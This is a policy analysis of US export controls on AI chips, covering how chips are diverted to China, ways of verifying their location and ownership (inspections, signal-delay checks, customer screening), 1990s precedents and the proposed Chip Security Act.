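SemiAnalysis argued that the AI Diffusion Rule's caps might not have reduced total shipments much, because companies would have built more in exempt countries or left the chips to large American cloud companies operating abroad. There would then be fewer chips in the capped countries and more elsewhere. The caps could still reduce diversion, but by shifting chips to owners who guard them better rather than by reducing the total.

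It is uncertain how much smuggling would move to other countries. Smugglers need a company, a plausible story, a freight agent and often a friendly insider, and arranging these in a new country takes time. Some countries are also more useful than others because of their freight links and existing contacts with China. But the alleged Supermicro route already crossed three jurisdictions before reaching China, so adding another would not have changed it much.

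### Small orders

A single value of e also doesn't capture the difference between large and small purchases. An intermediary called William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. A trader who buys 40 chips a month is much less conspicuous, and reporters have found dozens of such sellers. According to Epoch's summary of the press coverage, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips.

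The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception would have let a foreign buyer purchase as many H100s as Hao Global sent to China. That number slightly exceeds one year's allowance, but the buyer could have stayed within the limit by buying half in December and half in January.

The law also limits the original seller's responsibility for later resales. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server makers are liable only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. A few large distributors supply a much wider network of small resellers, so a chip can change hands several times before it reaches a trader Nvidia has never heard of.

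Small traders probably don't divert most of the chips. If 100 of them each moved 480 chips a year, they would divert 48,000, far fewer than the 280,000 Epoch estimates for 2025. A government with few investigators should therefore start with large orders. If it succeeds, small traders' share will grow, but licensing individual sales is an expensive way to catch someone who buys 40 chips at a time.

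### When no chip moves

The model is least useful for rented computing. If a Chinese company rents 50,000 chips in Johor, none of them has left its permitted location, so the formula gives zero, but the company can still train an AI model on them. This is why Epoch's estimate leaves rentals out. Grunewald counts both smuggled and remotely used chips, and thinks they probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

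Renting and smuggling can also substitute for each other. A company that can rent B300s legally in Malaysia has less reason to pay smugglers for them. The November 2026 rule restricting large rentals therefore removed one source of computing power for China but may have raised s, the share of chips that buyers want to divert. It will take time to see which effect is larger.

Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Even a perfect control on foreign data centres would not prevent this. On 12 November, a group of senators asked Commerce to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as well as with smuggling and remote access.

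### What data would settle the question

The most useful test would compare countries under different rules. Vietnam has required a licence since November 2023, while Malaysia did not until November 2026. The test would measure the gap between the server imports China records from each country and the exports that country records to China, relative to the number of AI chips the country received. A much smaller gap for Vietnam than for Malaysia would be some evidence that licences work. The two countries differ in other ways, so comparing the gap before and after 19 November 2026 would provide stronger evidence. If the gap fell for the five newly controlled countries and did not rise for their neighbours, that would support controls based on destination. If the same trade reappeared through Japan or the Philippines, that would suggest that smugglers had changed routes.

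Some of the data already exist. Epoch AI launched a tool in October 2026 that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. Researchers currently have to use price to tell AI servers from ordinary ones, so the customs categories would need to separate the two. BIS has better information in export filings and licence applications, which show who was supposed to receive how many chips. As Avellar and Grunewald note, though, these record shipments over time, not the chips still on site. BIS could publish totals by country and type of buyer without naming any company.

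To judge whether licensing itself reduces diversion, researchers would also need to know what happened to the buyers BIS refused and to a random sample of those it approved. A 2% refusal rate could mean either that few smugglers apply or that reviewers miss most of those who do.

Black-market prices are a quicker but less reliable signal. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that the price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. The cause could be that smugglers are finding it harder to get chips, but it could equally be that Chinese companies want more of them because they can no longer rent as many abroad, in which case smuggling might be increasing.

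Nvidia could publish how many of Megaspeed's chips it found in the additional warehouses, with serial numbers that investigators could check. This would settle how many of the missing chips have been located. In Epoch's list, the missing chips make up about 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two-fifths of all the computing power in its known cases.

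## What each design requires someone to verify

Two years after the Commerce Department opened its investigation, outsiders still cannot tell where all of Megaspeed's chips are. Every way of controlling chip exports depends on facts like this, but each requires different ones. A licensing officer needs to know who the real buyer is, while an official who runs a country allocation needs to know how many chips have arrived, left and worn out.

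| Design | Facts that someone must know | Who has them | How well others can confirm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each sale | The true buyer, the site and the intended use | The buyer and, in part, the seller | Buyer and site fairly well before shipment; later use poorly |
| Exemption | Who controls the company, and whether its chips stay where they should | The company | Ownership well for listed companies, less well for private ones; location well if the company accepts checks |
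| Country allocation | Every shipment, resale and retirement in the country | Exporters, customs officers and every owner | Licensed imports well; the rest poorly |
| 50% ratio for China | How many chips of each model went to American users and to China | A few chip designers and their distributors | Well, with an audit |
| 12 million TPP rental threshold | Who rents how much, and who owns the tenants | The data-centre operator | Quantities well; the real tenant less well |
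| No control on third countries | Whether a buyer is Chinese-owned or plans to resell | The buyer | Poorly, because BIS receives no application or customer report |

The ratio is the easiest to check. Few companies make chips that qualify, and an accountant could compare their figures with invoices and shipping records. But only chips for use in the United States should count, and a designer that sells through server makers and distributors may not know where the final owner installs them. If Nvidia counted 800,000 H200s as American and buyers had installed 5% of them abroad, the legal limit for China would be 20,000 chips too high. A chip that someone buys in Texas and smuggles to Shenzhen would also count as an American sale, so it would raise the limit by half a chip.

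A country allocation is much harder:

Chips in the country = imports − exports − retirements

BIS can add up the imports it licenses, but its general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. The only foreign buyers Avellar and Grunewald name as having to keep these logs are data-centre validated end users. BIS would have to rely on all other owners to report when a chip had left or stopped working. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, each such report would have made room for another import.

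Failure rates offer a partial check on reported losses. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a country with 50,000 chips should lose about 225 a year to faults. If its owners reported 5,000 failures, BIS would have good reason to ask for the dead chips. But owners also retire working chips when newer ones make them uneconomic, and BIS can't use a failure rate to determine whether those chips were scrapped or sent to China. A stricter rule would keep counting each chip until its owner proved that it had been destroyed or legally exported.

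The choice of design also affects whether officials can ask for evidence. BIS can make inspections a condition of a licence or an exemption. To visit a Malaysian company that could buy its chips without either, BIS would need the cooperation of the company or the Malaysian government.

### Ten methods and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate a method "high" if state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers would all find it difficult to evade. A sophisticated actor could get round a method rated "medium", and a moderately resourced actor could defeat one rated "low". The researchers based these ratings on judgement, not tests.

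They would divide the work among BIS, the exporting companies and independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. The table's last column, which is not part of their assessment, lists the designs each method would help most.

| Method | Rating | Who would do it | Designs it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | BIS, exporter or auditor | Licence, country allocation, ratio |
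| On-site inspection | High | BIS or auditor | Licence, exemption, country allocation |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | BIS or auditor | Exemption |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | BIS or auditor | Licence, exemption |
| Random return requests | High | BIS or auditor chooses; owner sends the chip | Exemption, country allocation |
| Delay-based location check | High | Chip designer builds it; exporter or user runs it at BIS's request | Licence, exemption, country allocation |
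| Enhanced customer screening | Medium | Exporter or auditor | Licence, exemption, headquarters test |
| Audit of customer screening | Medium | Auditor and BIS | Licence, headquarters test |
| Check of use against line of business | Low | Auditor | Licence |
| Audit of provisioned computing | Medium | Cloud provider, with BIS or an auditor | Rental threshold |

### Following the paperwork

To trace documents, an auditor picks some chips at random and follows them from the manufacturer to the final building. The auditor first compares the licence, purchase order and statement of use, then checks them against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. A shipment of 1,000 chips should stand out if the warehouse logged only 600.

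The method gets a low rating because people can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. It also becomes impractical after a few resales, since an American auditor has no general right to see a foreign reseller's books. Avellar and Grunewald think its most realistic use is to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers. That would be enough for most of the calculations for the ratio, but not for a country's total.

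### Inspectors and replica servers

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends in its licence, its inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then compare a random sample of machines with the list, which is much better at finding large diversions than small ones. Suppose the Johor company should have 1,000 H100s but has secretly sold 100. An inspector who looks for 30 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has sold only 10, the chance falls to about 26%, and the inspector would have to look for about 260 chips to raise it to 95%.

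This arithmetic works only if each serial number belongs to a real chip. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. An inspector who only counted stickers could have recorded every server on the list as present. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

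A physical count of chips needs a test that a replica would fail. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so an inspector can have the chip switched on and use the key to verify its identity. This takes longer than reading a label, but a small sample is enough to expose a large fraud. If half the servers are fake, testing five at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one fake. Inspectors can also check electricity use, though this is cruder. With cooling and networking, 1,000 busy H100s use about 1.4 megawatts, while replicas use no power.

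Avellar and Grunewald recommend probing the equipment and confirming the identity of everyone who shows inspectors around. Their high rating for on-site visits seems fair only if inspectors do both. The choice of auditor matters too. The indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor, and an exporter that pays for an audit may prefer one who asks few questions.

Inspecting a site by video costs less than travelling to it. BIS could install fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to watch nuclear material, or have staff carry a camera through the building on an auditor's instructions. Both methods get a medium rating because a company could send computer-generated video. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. However, a convincing replica could fool an auditor on video just as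 it could in person.

Random return requests remove the need for a site visit. BIS would choose a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would examine it and send it back. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so an occasional request shouldn't disrupt them much. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

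Their rating may be too high. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who was still in touch with the Chinese buyer could bring back one chip before the deadline. BIS could counter this by asking for 20 chips at once or shortening the deadline. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more sceptical. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them for *Should We Track AI Chips?* and reports that they found mail-in and video inspections not secure enough.

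All these checks start from a list of declared chips, so they can miss chips that nobody declared. An inspector in Johor can confirm that an approved operator still has its chips, but that does not show whether a trader next door has undeclared ones. The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq had a similar limitation. They concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear-weapons programme.

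### Computer inspections in the 1990s

The United States has required checks on exported computers before. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. It rated the computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. Close allies could buy freely, while the lowest tier faced a near-total ban. In the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000.

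Sellers of machines between those two figures had to work out whether the customer was civilian, and they sometimes got this wrong. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to a Russian nuclear-weapons laboratory and accepted a fine of $8.5 million.

By then Congress had tightened the system with a law that took effect in practice in 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and Commerce had to check each machine after shipment. In the first year Commerce checked only a minority of them, partly because China restricted visits.

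In 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined post-shipment checks on a wider range of goods. Commerce had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and completed checks on 428, or about 6%. GAO found that officials often didn't check whether buyers followed the licence conditions, and that some officials lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers didn't know what the conditions were.

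This record suggests that a legal duty to inspect every machine achieves little if the host government can refuse entry. BIS would do better to agree on access before chips leave and to make later shipments depend on it. Inspectors would also have to work from samples, because one order for Johor can contain 1,000 chips, whereas exporters sold hundreds of covered computers a year to third-tier countries in the late 1990s.

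GAO's findings also suggest that an official visiting a university could see a computer and still not know whether its users were modelling weather or designing a warhead. The same is true of a rack of H100s, though a cloud company usually keeps better records of its users than a university did in 1999.

### What a signal delay can prove

Chips could also report their location without a visit. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies using its cryptographic key, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

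Maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A landmark in Singapore would be about 1,970 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip replies to it within 13 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,950 kilometres away, which rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A chip in Johor should reply well within that time. Any time a chip spends preparing its reply only makes it look farther away than it is, so the limit still holds.

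A slow reply proves much less, because a delay of 40 milliseconds only puts the chip within 6,000 kilometres of the landmark, a range that can include both Johor and Shenzhen. Near China's borders, the method also needs landmarks closer to the chips. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from the frontier, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds to show that a chip is outside China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds the method much less precise than satellite positioning, but harder to fake and precise enough for export controls.

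Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to deceive the system. An owner could hide a chip's location by sending its reply on a detour, but the delay should arouse suspicion. A smuggler could use unusually fast private fibre to make a chip in China seem closer, which could fool a test based on ordinary internet speeds but not one based on the speed of light. To beat the speed-of-light test, the smuggler would have to take over a landmark or copy the chip's secret key so that another machine in Johor could answer for it.

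A chip that does not respond at all is a harder problem. It may be broken, switched off, stored in a warehouse, or running in Shenzhen with no connection to the landmark. Location checks therefore work best with a registry that lists each chip's owner and site. Investigators could then ignore the chips that respond promptly from the right place and ask owners about the rest.

The checks also can't start until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network. In the Supermicro case, a location check might have shown only that the servers had never come online in Thailand. American authorities have secretly placed trackers in high-risk shipments to follow them in transit, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging is of little use after smugglers repack the goods.

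Delay checks would be cheap for chipmakers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget.

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. They judged that only these two methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to qualify today. They would keep inspections for follow-up, which makes sense because officials can use a missing reply to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it what happened.

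### Owners and tenants

Location checks don't show who owns or uses a chip. If the Johor company illegally sells its H100s to a Shenzhen group's Malaysian subsidiary, the chips may stay in the same building and keep passing the checks. Someone has to look into the companies involved to detect the sale.

Under enhanced customer screening, an exporter would ask who owns the buyer, who its directors and large shareholders are, where its data centres are and how it plans to use the chips. The exporter, or specialised software, would compare the answers with corporate filings and government blacklists. Avellar and Grunewald would require this for high-risk sales, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's business. Screening gets a medium rating because databases can be out of date and a careful smuggler can hide a Chinese owner behind several companies. Each check also covers the buyer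 only as it is that day, so an exemption would need repeated screening.

Exporters profit from sales, so they have a reason not to screen buyers too closely. Independent auditors could review an exporter's screening, and BIS could compare the customers the exporter reported with shipment records to find any it left out. A simpler check is to compare a buyer's stated use with its line of business. This might catch a drone distributor that orders enough chips for a supercomputer, but a smuggler with enough money can buy a plausible company, so the method gets a low rating.

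The November 2026 rental threshold requires different records. A data-centre operator already knows how many chips each customer uses, because it needs this information for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes collecting such records as a measure governments could use now. An auditor could compare the billing records with the logs that assign chips to customers and with the centre's power use.

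However, the calculation that Avellar and Grunewald propose for these audits does not quite fit the threshold, which applies to the computing power available at one time. They would have providers report each customer's total computing over six months, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time in use and the share of that speed actually achieved. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s for 30 days has 7.9 million TPP and stays under the limit. If it rents 1,500 for 10 days, it does the same amount of computing but has 23.7 million TPP, almost twice the limit. Auditors of the November rule would therefore need the peak number of chips and the dates as well as the total.

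They would also need to know who the tenant was. A Singaporean reseller might rent 1,000 chips and pass them all on to a company in Hangzhou, and the operator's bills would show only the reseller. A tenant could also split its work among several providers, and none of them would see all of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. This would help against front companies, but customers would reasonably want limits on what their provider tells its competitors.

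The exception for commercial recommender systems depends on what the tenant is running. Software can often infer this from a machine's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a study in which software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but the customers in that study had no reason to hide what they were running. Telling a shop's recommender from a language model is a different task, and a dishonest tenant would try to make the two look alike. For now, BIS would probably have to rely on contracts and occasional questions.

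Chips could eventually meter their own use. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The meters are too far off to help BIS enforce a threshold that took effect in November.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips are. The House version of the Chip Security Act dates from 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill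 with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and they expected a House vote as soon as that week.

A June version shows how the system could work, although negotiators may have since changed the details. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have given Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. Commerce could accept regular on-site audits, delay-based checks, or statements from US-headquartered companies that they still control all their chips. It could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

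The last of these options would require an American cloud company to certify that it kept continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. This would fill a gap in the November 2026 exclusion for American buyers in the five countries. The exclusion requires reports on sales but apparently no later check on the chips. The amendment also called for Commerce to assess whether it could relax controls on countries where chips carry these mechanisms. Malaysia could then gain easier access regardless of where its companies are headquartered.

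In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but in December 2025 it announced software that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

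Trade associations also want the technology proven at global scale before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a "Catch-22" because companies can't prove it at that scale without deploying it. The group points to working prototypes on the H100. These show that such a system can be built, but not how often it would raise false alarms across millions of chips. A year of trials in Singapore and Malaysia could test that before Commerce relied on the system elsewhere.

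Nvidia also objects on security grounds. The company says its chips have no hidden means of remote control and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times (2025)). A location check need not let anyone control a chip, and Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The worry is still understandable, because Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify that licence before the chip could connect.

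Other critics doubt that location is the right thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but a weak one for rejecting location checks, because many of the chips in the known smuggling cases allegedly crossed a border.

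Supporters of tighter controls have the opposite complaint. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill now gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original, and that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A smuggler who knows the date can borrow chips for the day. Rehman also objects that the bill would let Commerce keep a record of every chip's location and user but not require it to. This seems the most important omission, because officials can't notice that a chip hasn't responded unless they know it should have.

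The June text was weaker than the committee's version here too. In March the bill required companies to tell BIS if a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was outside forbidden locations after a reasonable time for repairs. By June it said only that the final rule "may include" such a duty. If Commerce leaves it out, this law would not require Nvidia to tell anyone if it learned that 500 chips in Johor had stopped responding.

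The defence bill would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. Commerce would then need reliable records of tenants as well as chips, and the bill's location checks can't supply them.
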